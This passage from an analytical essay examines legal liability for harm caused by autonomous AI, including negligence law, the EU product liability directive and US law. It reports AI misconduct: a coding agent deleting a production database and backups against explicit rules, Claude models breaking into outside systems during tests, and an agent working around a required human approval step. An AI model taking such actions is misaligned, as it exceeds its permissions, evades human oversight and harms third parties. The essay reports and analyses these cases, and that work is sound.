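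The spam filter prevented any real harm. Without it, the tip might have wasted days of detectives' time and raised the hopes of the victim's family for nothing. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it could show that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm.

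### War

The decision that caused by far the most deaths in these cases may not have been autonomous. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American missiles struck an elementary school in Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports more than 150 deaths, and *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a United Nations mission that counted 157.

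The US military used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Erfan writes that Bloomberg's sources, who were officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. In the headline, Erfan writes that the Pentagon blamed AI, which overstates the officials' account. An analyst with the same old images might also have mistaken the school for a military building.

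The people who have spoken publicly about the final decision attribute it to a human. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made it. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which trained Claude, the model that Maven reportedly ran at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei had said a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Neither man was present when the decision was made. The military opened an inquiry in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but the military has not published the results.

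If an officer approved the target, the strike was formally not an autonomous decision, but whether the officer really made the decision depends largely on what they could see and how long they had. Erfan reports that the military relied on the system for work that used to take analysts hours. Someone who has no time to repeat that work can approve or reject a recommendation but can't properly check it. The same doubt arises over the Dutch official who was given an unexplained score and the Cigna doctor who, if the complaint is right, refused a claim every second. In each case, a court would need detailed evidence of an ordinary working day to know whether the person actually made a decision.

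No court has held anyone accountable for Minab. American law bars most claims against the government for harm done in combat or in a foreign country, so the families would struggle to sue even with perfect evidence. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that the military has not officially acknowledged responsibility. The military has tightened its targeting procedures, partly by using more AI to verify intelligence.

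### What incident collections can show

Several organisations collect cases like these. The AI Incident Database gathers press coverage, and its entry on PocketOS includes Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of such cases. Its summaries are AI-generated and carry a notice that they don't represent the OECD's official views.

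These collections show what can go wrong. A company would now have trouble saying that it couldn't have foreseen a coding agent wiping a customer's live data and backups together, though it might have said so before April 2026. A well-documented entry can also show how long a fault went unnoticed and which companies were involved.

They are less reliable on the details that decide a legal case. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to an agent "misinterpreting a routine task", but Brinsa describes an agent that broke explicit rules. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) describes a cancelled reservation, while the Australian government refers to a place on a waiting list. The categories are also so broad that a single collection can include a fatal car crash,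 a chatbot that misstated Air Canada's refund policy and a deleted database.

Publicity affects which incidents get into the collections. People know about the PocketOS incident because the company's founder wrote a long post that spread widely. The Philadelphia tip would still be in a spam folder if Anthropic hadn't searched its own records. A company that looks hard for mistakes and publishes them can therefore seem more dangerous than one that never looks. A patient who recovers from a wrong dose without learning of the mistake doesn't appear in any collection.

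Above all, the collections don't count the decisions that went right, so they can't provide an error rate. If recorded incidents double from 100 to 200 while the number of decisions grows tenfold, the rate has fallen by 80%, but anyone who looks only at the collection will think the problem is getting worse.

Even when a company publishes a total, the incident rate depends on which records it counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did), which gives a rate of one incident per 120 million. But most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, without which a model can't break into outside systems. Among the 9.2 million that showed possible signs, the rate is one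 in 2.3 million. An earlier search covered only 141,000 transcripts, all from hacking tests where Claude might have been online, and found three of the four incidents, or one in 47,000.

In a different hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

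None of these rates would help an insurer set a premium for the pharmacy chain. The insurer would need to know how many repeat prescriptions such agents handle and how many they get wrong. A collection of incidents includes, at best, some of the mistakes, and not the total number of prescriptions.

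## The view that existing law is enough

Robodebt's victims and Gene Lokken's family didn't need a special law about AI to sue. Many lawyers think ordinary rules, mainly contract and negligence, can deal with autonomous decisions too. The fullest defence of this view is the statement the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. Six barristers drafted it, consulting a wider group of academics and practitioners.

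### The Taskforce's argument

The people and companies that build, sell or deploy an AI system can owe a duty to others, although the system itself can't. The Taskforce therefore looks for someone who took on responsibility for the harm, usually in a contract, or who was careless. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce expects the difficulties to be no greater than those courts have already overcome with other new technologies.

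Judges have a long record of extending old rules to new facts. Solicitors Journal cites the railways, which helped shape modern ideas of reasonable care and foreseeable harm, and mass manufacturing. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had found a snail in her ginger beer. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone, but the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes its consumers a duty of care. The pharmacy patient, who has no contract with the software firm, is in much the same position.

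A general duty of reasonable care also has practical advantages over a detailed statute. Nobody has to define AI or guess which systems will exist in five years, and the standard rises without new legislation as better safeguards become common. Under this duty, a company that tests its system properly is better off than one that doesn't, which isn't always true if both must pay for every accident.

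An AI system's lack of legal personhood does cause a problem. If a pharmacist carelessly doubles a dose, the pharmacy chain is vicariously liable even if its managers did everything right. But vicarious liability depends on a wrong by another person, so a chain that replaces the pharmacist with an AI system isn't vicariously liable for the same mistake, and the patient has one less way to get compensation.

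The doctrine of non-delegable duty fills part of this gap. Some organisations owe duties that they can't pass on by giving the work to somebody else. The Taskforce's example is a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service that buys a diagnostic tool. A&O Shearman explains that the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer.

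These duties are rare, however, and it isn't clear that one would help if nobody had been careless. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), two lawyers at Shoosmiths, say the usual rule makes an organisation liable for the negligence of whoever does the work for it. If courts keep to that rule, a patient still has to show that a supplier was careless.

Several parties may also contribute to one harm. The usual "but for" test can then be impossible to meet, and the Taskforce thinks courts could apply the principle of "material contribution" instead. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin repeat the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and one using AI, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold.

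If three plants each discharge 60 units of waste and damage starts at 100, no plant could have caused the damage alone, but removing any one of them would still leave 120 units. Each plant's owner could therefore argue that its own waste made no difference. Under the material contribution principle, all three can be liable. An agent's error might build up in a similar way from a vague instruction, poor data and loose limits. The principle would help connect a careless company to the harm, but it doesn't apply to a company that took proper care.

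Contributory negligence applies to AI too. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's examples of users who ignore a system's instructions or don't step in when errors first appear. Such mistakes can reduce a claim but never defeat it.

The Taskforce also thinks that professionals could be liable for *not* using AI. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the Taskforce's example of a solicitor who doesn't tell a client that an AI tool could help to review a large volume of documents. Another example is a radiologist who doesn't use a system that could have detected a cancer. A&O Shearman suggests that liability is likely only where the tool could have made a major difference. Even so, the risk of liability gives a hospital a legal reason to switch to a machine that is clearly more accurate than its doctors.

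The statement doesn't bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it and find it persuasive. Whittaker, who sat on the expert group, points out that courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets. The statement also doesn't cover data protection or the use of AI by public authorities, so it wouldn't have settled much about Robodebt or the Dutch benefits scandal.

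Lawyers in Singapore have come to a similar but more hesitant view. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarises discussions among more than twenty members of the country's legal community, including staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Most thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. But some thought proving a case against an AI system was far harder than proving other cases, and the group left open who should bear a loss that nobody could foresee. The Singapore paper deals only with agents, while the Taskforce considers AI in general, which may explain some of the difference in confidence. Even the Taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops further.

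### Negligence in the pharmacy case

If English law applied to the pharmacy case, the patient would have the strongest claim, for 80,000 euros against the chain. A pharmacy owes its patients a duty of care whatever tools it uses. To decide whether the chain breached that duty, a court would ask how the chain chose and tested the agent, and whether it was reasonable to let any agent send out prescriptions without a pharmacist's check. A fixed limit that blocked unexplained jumps in dose would have cost little, so leaving it out would look careless.

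To prove causation, the patient must show that a check or a limit would probably have prevented the overdose. The chain might reply that the agent's decision, not the chain's carelessness, caused the overdose. That argument can work when another person freely chooses to do harm. But Mandagere reports that the Taskforce compares an autonomous system to a child, whose acts usually don't relieve a careless adult of liability, even when they are deliberate. Foreseeability is easy to show, because an overdose is an obvious risk in a pharmacy.

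If the chain was careless, the patient should therefore recover the full 80,000 euros. If the patient had ignored an obvious warning on the packet and the court assigned the patient 10% of the blame for that, the award would fall to 72,000 euros.

After paying, the chain could claim a contribution from the software firm, but only if the firm is also liable to the patient. Because the firm's tool has one narrow purpose, the Taskforce's example of scan-reading software suggests by analogy that the firm may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that pharmacists would find hard to detect. A duty is also more likely if the firm has sent out updates to fix safety problems. A&O Shearman acknowledges that this could discourage updates, but argues that a software firm would probably run a greater risk by withholding them. If the court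 made the firm responsible for 40% of the full award, the chain would get back 32,000 euros.

It is harder to hold the laboratory liable. Whittaker explains that the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that it couldn't foresee or that others hadn't tested enough. The patient would have to show that the laboratory should have expected unsupervised dispensing and done something about it.

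Whether the chain can recover its own loss of 200,000 euros depends mainly on its contract with the software firm. Refunds and wasted stock probably count as pure economic loss, so a negligence claim would require the firm to have taken on responsibility towards the chain. The chain might be able to show this, since the two dealt with each other directly. It would then have to prove that the firm had designed or tested the agent carelessly and that better work would have prevented the error. It should easily be able to show that the loss was foreseeable, because a dispensing error naturally leads to refunds.

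But a court wouldn't normally let the chain use negligence to get around a valid limit in the contract. If the contract capped the firm's liability at one year's fees, or 40,000 euros, the chain would have to bear at least 160,000 euros itself, however careless the firm had been. Without a cap, the firm could be liable for the whole loss and unable to pass any of it on because of the laboratory's terms. A&O Shearman calls this position the "squeezed middle".

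The wholesaler has the weakest claim, although it did nothing wrong and had no chance to negotiate. Its loss of 50,000 euros may also be pure economic loss, and the chain never took on any responsibility towards it. Unless a court treats the altered records as damaged property, the claim could fail at the first step, which is to show that the chain owed the wholesaler a duty. The Singapore group saw a similar problem in an invented case about Alice, whose personal agent hacks a cloud provider to book her a class. The law has to require some relationship between a company and the people its agent might harm, because otherwise the company would owe a duty to everyone.

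If the wholesaler did establish a duty, it could argue that the chain was careless to let the agent reach other companies' systems. Causation would be fairly simple to prove if the logs showed that the agent had changed the records. Foreseeability would again be hard to prove. IMDA notes that hacking was arguably an abnormal escalation for an assistant meant for daily errands, and the chain could say the same about an agent meant to order medicines. The wholesaler could easily bear the whole loss of 50,000 euros.

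### Courts and legislatures at work

Courts have so far readily rejected companies' attempts to blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered advice from the airline's website chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about bereavement fares. The chatbot's reply wrongly stated that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare afterwards, and the airline refused to pay the difference.

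Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for wrong information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

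The ruling doesn't bind other courts. The case was also easier than the wholesaler's would be, because Moffatt was a customer who had asked the company a question and relied on the answer.

In LG München I (2026), a Munich court considered two publishers' complaint about the AI summaries that other people saw at the top of Google's search results. When someone searched for the name of the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the summary answered that the business was known for dubious practices. It had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

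The court ruled on 28 May 2026 that the summaries were Google's own statements, because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence how it worked. Google had argued that users could follow the links and knew that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a speaker is still responsible for a false statement that others could disprove by research, and that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check them. They also worried about leaving a gap in the law, because no other website had made these claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers might have had no way to stop them.

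Google must not repeat most of the claims and can be fined up to 250,000 euros for each breach. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that the company planned to appeal. The ruling is good evidence that a court can attribute an AI system's output to the company behind it. It is much weaker evidence that negligence law can compensate victims, because the court issued a preliminary order to stop, which doesn't require fault under German law, and the publishers weren't claiming damages.

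In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered software that acted rather than gave information. A cryptocurrency exchange had failed to update security credentials, and automated trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted to undo them as a mistake. The majority upheld the trades because it found that the programmer of the other side's software had not known of any mistake when writing it. A dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader could have seen the result as anything but an error.

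Companies can therefore be bound by deals that no human approved. But IMDA doubts whether the majority's approach suits AI agents. The exchange's case involved programs that followed fixed rules, whereas an agent can make choices that its programmer never considered.

Under AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A pharmacy chain, for example, couldn't argue that its AI agent had doubled a dose on its own.

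AB 316 rules out an excuse that had already failed in British Columbia, but keeps the defences that are more likely to succeed. The chain could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the overdose, that something else caused it, or that the software firm was more to blame. The patient would still have to prove carelessness, and the statute doesn't set out how the laboratory, the software firm and the chain should divide the loss.

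The Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits more generally. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, think existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". This view has some merit, since a company usually knows more about its own system than a regulator does.

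But existing law often doesn't make the creators liable. According to an essay in Noema, American AI developers are liable only if they leave out well-established precautions and the victim can prove that those precautions would have prevented the injury. English law, as the Taskforce describes it, is most lenient toward the companies that make general-purpose models. Taken literally, Bessent's remark describes strict liability, and extending that to AI in general would probably require the new rules that the administration wants to avoid. Legal experts also told Bloomberg that current law may be inadequate for agents that act on their own, partly because the main American hacking law requires proof of intent.

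### When everyone was careful

Negligence law gives a victim nothing if nobody was negligent. Suppose that the chain tested its agent for months, the software firm built in sensible limits and the laboratory ran every standard evaluation, but the agent still doubles the dose because of an interaction that no test had revealed. Freshfields quotes the Taskforce as saying that, outside the narrow area of product liability, "the risk of harm lies where it falls" if nobody was at fault. In the pharmacy case, the patient has to bear the 80,000 euros.

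The Singapore group accepted that Alice's agent could have broken into the cloud provider's service even if every company involved had taken reasonable care. Alice had told the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive, and the provider had industry-standard security. The agent broke in because it needed a document with her details while the service was down for maintenance, Alice was asleep and the class was about to fill up. One member of the group described a real agent that was supposed to get the head of engineering's approval before releasing a software fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step.

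Defenders of existing law reply that a defendant doesn't have to foresee the particular error, usually only the general kind of harm. The leading case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workers left an open manhole unattended in an Edinburgh street, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that nobody would have predicted, and suffered severe burns. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them. IMDA applies the same reasoning to a trading agent that loses money by stealing from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen the theft, but it should have foreseen that a trading agent could cause financial losses.

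This reply works well in the patient's case, since the harm is an overdose whatever went wrong inside the agent. It works less well in the wholesaler's case, because the result depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. The court could call it "financial loss", which was foreseeable, or "corruption of a stranger's records", which may not have been. Some of the Singapore group went further and argued that everyone knows agents are unpredictable, so companies that use them should expect unexpected behaviour. If courts accepted that argument without specifying a kind of harm, almost anything an agent did would count as foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement would no longer limit liability.

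The reply also deals with only half of the objection. The workers in *Hughes* had been careless, and the dispute was over how far their liability extended. A company that took reasonable care isn't liable, even for a kind of harm that everyone could foresee.

The best answer from defenders of existing law is that reasonable care can be demanding, so negligence law can still push companies towards better testing. A company that can't predict what its agent will do may need to test it for longer, restrict its permissions or keep a person in charge. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, it is careless to leave out a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, meaning the reduction in the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. English courts weigh similar considerations without a formula.

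The losses in the pharmacy case total 330,000 euros. If a dose limit costs 3,000 euros a year and reduces the yearly chance of such an accident from 5% to 1%, it prevents an expected loss of 13,200 euros a year, so leaving it out is careless. If another round of testing costs 20,000 euros a year and reduces the chance from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents an expected loss of only 1,650 euros a year, and a reasonable company can skip it.

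Courts don't have to accept an industry's usual precautions as sufficient. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tug owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most other tug companies didn't supply them. An AI company that runs only the same tests as its competitors could lose for the same reason. But the claimant has to identify a precaution that was available at the time, which is difficult when even the developers don't know how to prevent that kind of error.

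Negligence can therefore give companies good reasons to be careful and still leave some victims without compensation. In the example, a chain that installs the dose limit and skips the extra testing has done all that the law requires, but it still has a 1% chance of an accident each year. If 1,000 chains did the same, there would be about ten accidents a year, and the injured patients would have no negligence claim.

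## The view that AI should be treated as a product

Those ten patients a year might do better under product liability, which doesn't require proof that anyone was careless.

The idea comes from accidents with ordinary goods. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a bottle exploded in the hand of Gladys Escola, a waitress in California. She won because the court inferred that the bottler must have been negligent. One of the judges, Roger Traynor, argued that the company should pay even if it had been careful, since it could guard against such accidents better than its customers could. It could also insure against the remaining risk and spread the cost over everyone who bought a drink. American courts adopted this reasoning in the 1960s, and European legislators followed in 1985.

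The argument carries over to AI fairly well. A patient can't inspect an ordering agent or negotiate over its price. If 1,000 chains use the agent and it injures ten patients a year in total, each with a claim of 80,000 euros, the software firm can cover the claims by charging each chain another 800 euros a year.

Some politicians want to go further than current European law. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak told the European Parliament in October, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Van Sparrentak wants a new liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But that law mainly sets safety duties and fines, and it gives injured people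 no right to damages.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) already treats AI much like a phone charger. It replaces the 1985 rules, which left room for dispute over whether software was a product, and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which a correction changed in May.)

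Article 4 lists software as a product. This applies whether the software runs on the customer's own computer or in the cloud. The European Union adds in the recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company also counts as a manufacturer if it sells someone else's agent under its own brand. Open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a firm that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

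Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction and sued. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The maker of a chatbot that gave the same advice could try the same defence, and the claimant would reply that software had produced the answer. The defence would be much weaker for an agent that sends out the wrong tablets, because the harm comes from what the software did.

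Under Article 5, only natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, have a right to compensation. However, an insurer that has paid a patient's hospital bill can take over the patient's claim.

Article 6 covers only certain kinds of damage. These include death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. Property is also covered unless the owner used it only for work, but data is excluded if the owner used it for work at all. If a defective agent wrecks a laptop that a photographer used both for work and privately, the photographer can claim for the laptop but not for files that served both purposes. Claimants can also recover losses that follow from covered damage, such as wages lost during a hospital stay.

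The directive doesn't cover money lost in any other way. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details must bear any losses themselves. The directive doesn't cover discrimination or breaches of privacy either. Most of the harm that AI and simpler software have caused so far would therefore fall outside it, wherever the harm occurred. Knight Capital, PocketOS and Hugging Face are companies, and Robodebt's victims mainly lost money.

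The Hugging Face attack would raise a further problem because OpenAI's agents were still in testing. A manufacturer isn't liable under the directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that recent incidents have intensified the debate over harm during testing, which helps explain van Sparrentak's demand.

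### Who is liable, and the defences

Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable, along with the manufacturer of any defective component that made the product defective. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative. A distributor is liable only if no company higher up the supply chain in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one within a month.

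Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and if it increases or changes the danger. A chain that adjusted the agent's opening hours wouldn't meet this test, but one that retrained an ordering agent to choose doses probably would.

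An AI system can also change substantially through its own continuous learning. Under the directive's recitals, the changed system counts as a product that enters the market when the change occurs, which restarts the ten-year limit on claims. An agent sold before 9 December 2026 could therefore come under the new rules if it changes substantially after that date.

The manufacturer of a kettle can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the kettle left the factory. Article 11 removes this defence when the defect comes from software or updates that the manufacturer still controls, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A firm has control for as long as it can send updates, so few sellers of cloud-based agents could use the defence.

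In AI cases, the most important defence requires the manufacturer to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. A court would consider the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a small firm couldn't defend itself by saying it hadn't read the research. The manufacturer would also have to keep up with new findings while it controlled the agent.

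It isn't clear how often this defence would succeed. AI models are known to sometimes make inexplicable mistakes, but a firm could argue that nobody could have discovered the particular flaw. An English court rejected a similar argument in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), under Britain's version of the 1985 rules. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some blood carried the virus but had no way to tell which bags did. The judge held that the defence protects only against unknown risks, and this risk was known. If European courts took the same approach, the defence would rarely help an AI company.

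Countries can also decline to offer the defence that a flaw was undiscoverable. An overview by the law firm Covington (2025), updated in August 2026, lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland will continue not to offer it. A patient harmed by such a flaw could therefore be entitled to full compensation in Finland but receive nothing in Germany.

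Each member state must pass its own law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve states had draft laws and seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October, while Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Until a state acts, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can.

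### The pharmacy case under the directive

The patient suffered a bodily injury, so the directive could cover the whole 80,000 euros. The software firm is liable if its agent was defective. The laboratory is also liable if a defect in its model caused the problem, unless it proves that the fault lay in the firm's design or instructions. If both are liable, the patient can collect the full amount from either.

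The chain only used the agent, so it isn't liable under the directive, but the patient can still sue it for negligence. The software firm can't reduce the patient's award by showing that the chain was also careless or by relying on a contractual limit on liability. It can then seek a contribution from the chain or the laboratory under national law, but the ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person. The laboratory's terms may therefore still limit what the firm can recover, leaving it in the "squeezed middle".

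Neither the chain nor the wholesaler can claim under the directive, because they are companies. It also doesn't cover their types of loss. The chain lost refunded money and stock held for business purposes, and the wholesaler's records were business data, which the directive wouldn't cover even if the wholesaler were a self-employed person. The directive could compensate 80,000 of the 330,000 euros, or a little under a quarter. Recovering the rest depends on contract and negligence law.

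### When a wrong decision is a defect

The patient's claim depends on whether a doubled dose makes the agent defective. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires, and expectations are higher for more dangerous products. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, and it can't avoid liability just by listing every possible side effect.

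Treating AI as a product doesn't settle how many mistakes the public should expect. Suppose that an agent fills a million repeat prescriptions a year and injures 100 patients by getting the strength wrong. Competent pharmacists would have injured 300, and a simple dose limit would have prevented 80 of the agent's mistakes. If any harmful wrong output is a defect, all 100 patients can claim. If the agent is defective only when it makes more mistakes than a competent human, none of them can. If it is defective whenever a safer design was feasible, only the 80 patients whom the dose limit would have protected can claim.

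Under the law on manufacturing defects, a bottle that explodes is defective even if the factory's other million bottles are sound, because it isn't what the factory meant to produce. A patient who received a doubled dose because of an AI agent's mistake could argue that this single output was defective in the same way. The software firm would answer that nothing went wrong in production, since every copy of the agent is identical and the mistake came from their shared design.

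The judge in the blood case held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, even though nobody could have avoided the infection. Later English judges have been less strict with producers. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), which concerned a broken hip implant, the court held that it could weigh a product's risks against its benefits and found no defect.

One test treats an AI system as defective if it makes more mistakes than a competent human would. The test is appealing because people who switch from a pharmacist to a machine can reasonably expect not to be worse off. But a good average can hide mistakes that no pharmacist would make, such as giving an adult dose to a baby. The test also becomes very lenient once machines are much better than people. A rival to Microsoft's diagnostic system could make three times as many mistakes on the same simulated cases and still make fewer than the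 doctors did, although no hospital that knew the figures would want it.

Another difficulty is that when the agent fails the test, nobody can tell which patients the pharmacists would not have injured. Suppose the agent injured 500 patients and pharmacists would have injured 300. The agent is responsible for 200 extra injuries, and each injured patient has a 40% chance of being among them. A court that required each patient to prove that the excess risk probably caused their injury would reject all 500 claims. The agent would have to injure more than twice as many patients as the pharmacists before any patient could win on statistical evidence alone.

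To show that a safer design was feasible, the claimant has to identify something the manufacturer could have built differently. For an agent, this may be as simple as a dose limit or a rule that it must ask before acting. It is harder if the only possible improvement was a better model. Under Article 7, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a new model that makes half as many mistakes doesn't by itself make the old one defective. But if the software firm still controls the old agent, a court can take later expectations into account, and these are likely to rise as better models spread.

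Article 7 doesn't require courts to use any of these tests, and they may well use different ones for different tasks. Most people would expect a dispensing agent to copy the dose correctly from the patient's file or stop and ask, so one unexplained doubling could be enough to show a defect. A shadow on a scan is ambiguous even to a good radiologist, so a single missed tumour proves little without evidence about the system's error rate or design.

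If the overdose came from the manager's message about doubling up before the holiday, the firm would probably still be liable. The directive counts reasonably foreseeable misuse as part of a product's use, including mistakes people make because they aren't concentrating. Busy managers predictably write vague messages, and an agent that handles medicines ought to ask for clarification.

A finding of defect could also help other victims, because a court may then treat other products from the same production series as defective. The Court of Justice developed this rule in a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which nobody can safely test inside a patient. The rule would suit identical copies of an AI agent even better.

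### American law

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and many states developed it with physical objects in mind. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court considered a risk-assessment algorithm that New Jersey's courts used when deciding whom to release before trial. A man released under this system allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers three days later, and Rodgers's mother sued the foundation that had developed the algorithm. The court rejected the claim because the algorithm was neither a commercial item nor similar to a physical object, so it wasn't a product under New Jersey law.

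A federal court in Florida reached the opposite conclusion in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. The judge allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, to proceed, but not claims over the ideas the chatbots expressed. This resembles the European distinction between software and information. The judge's distinction should also help the victims of AI agents, because an agent that sends out the wrong tablets isn't expressing an idea.

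The ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. A Florida jury did hold Tesla partly liable in 2025 for a crash involving its driver-assistance software, but a car is plainly a product. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI has since gone bankrupt. A claim against a manufacturer is worth little if the manufacturer can't pay. The EU's directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up compensation schemes for this situation.

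In 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would treat every AI system as a product under federal law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a later push by senators from both parties for civil and criminal liability. The *AI LEAD Act* will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

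The bill contains two different standards. A developer, which in the bill includes a firm like the integrator, would be strictly liable for a "defective condition" that makes a product unreasonably dangerous, even if it had taken all possible care. But a claim about defective design would require proof that the developer had failed to take reasonable care and, normally, that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. The bill defines design to include training, testing and even "unexpected skills or behaviors", so developers would argue that almost every mistake an agent makes is a design matter. If courts agreed, little of the strict liability would remain.

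In other ways, the bill is broader than the directive. It covers financial and reputational harm, and it would stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract. The pharmacy chain would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the agent or deliberately misused it. It could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. It is unclear whether the wholesaler could recover its 50,000 euros, because the bill refers to harm to businesses but lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general as able to sue.

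### Whether "defect" adds anything to negligence

Every statistical system makes some mistakes. *Revised EU directive could protect against some AI risks* (2026), a reader's letter in The Irish Times, argues that nobody can guarantee that an AI system is correct or test it fully in advance. Critics of the product approach think this creates a dilemma. If every harmful mistake is a defect, the manufacturer has to pay for all the harm these mistakes cause, even when the product is much safer than the people it replaces. If only some are, a court has to weigh costs and benefits, as in a negligence case, to decide how safe the product should reasonably have been.

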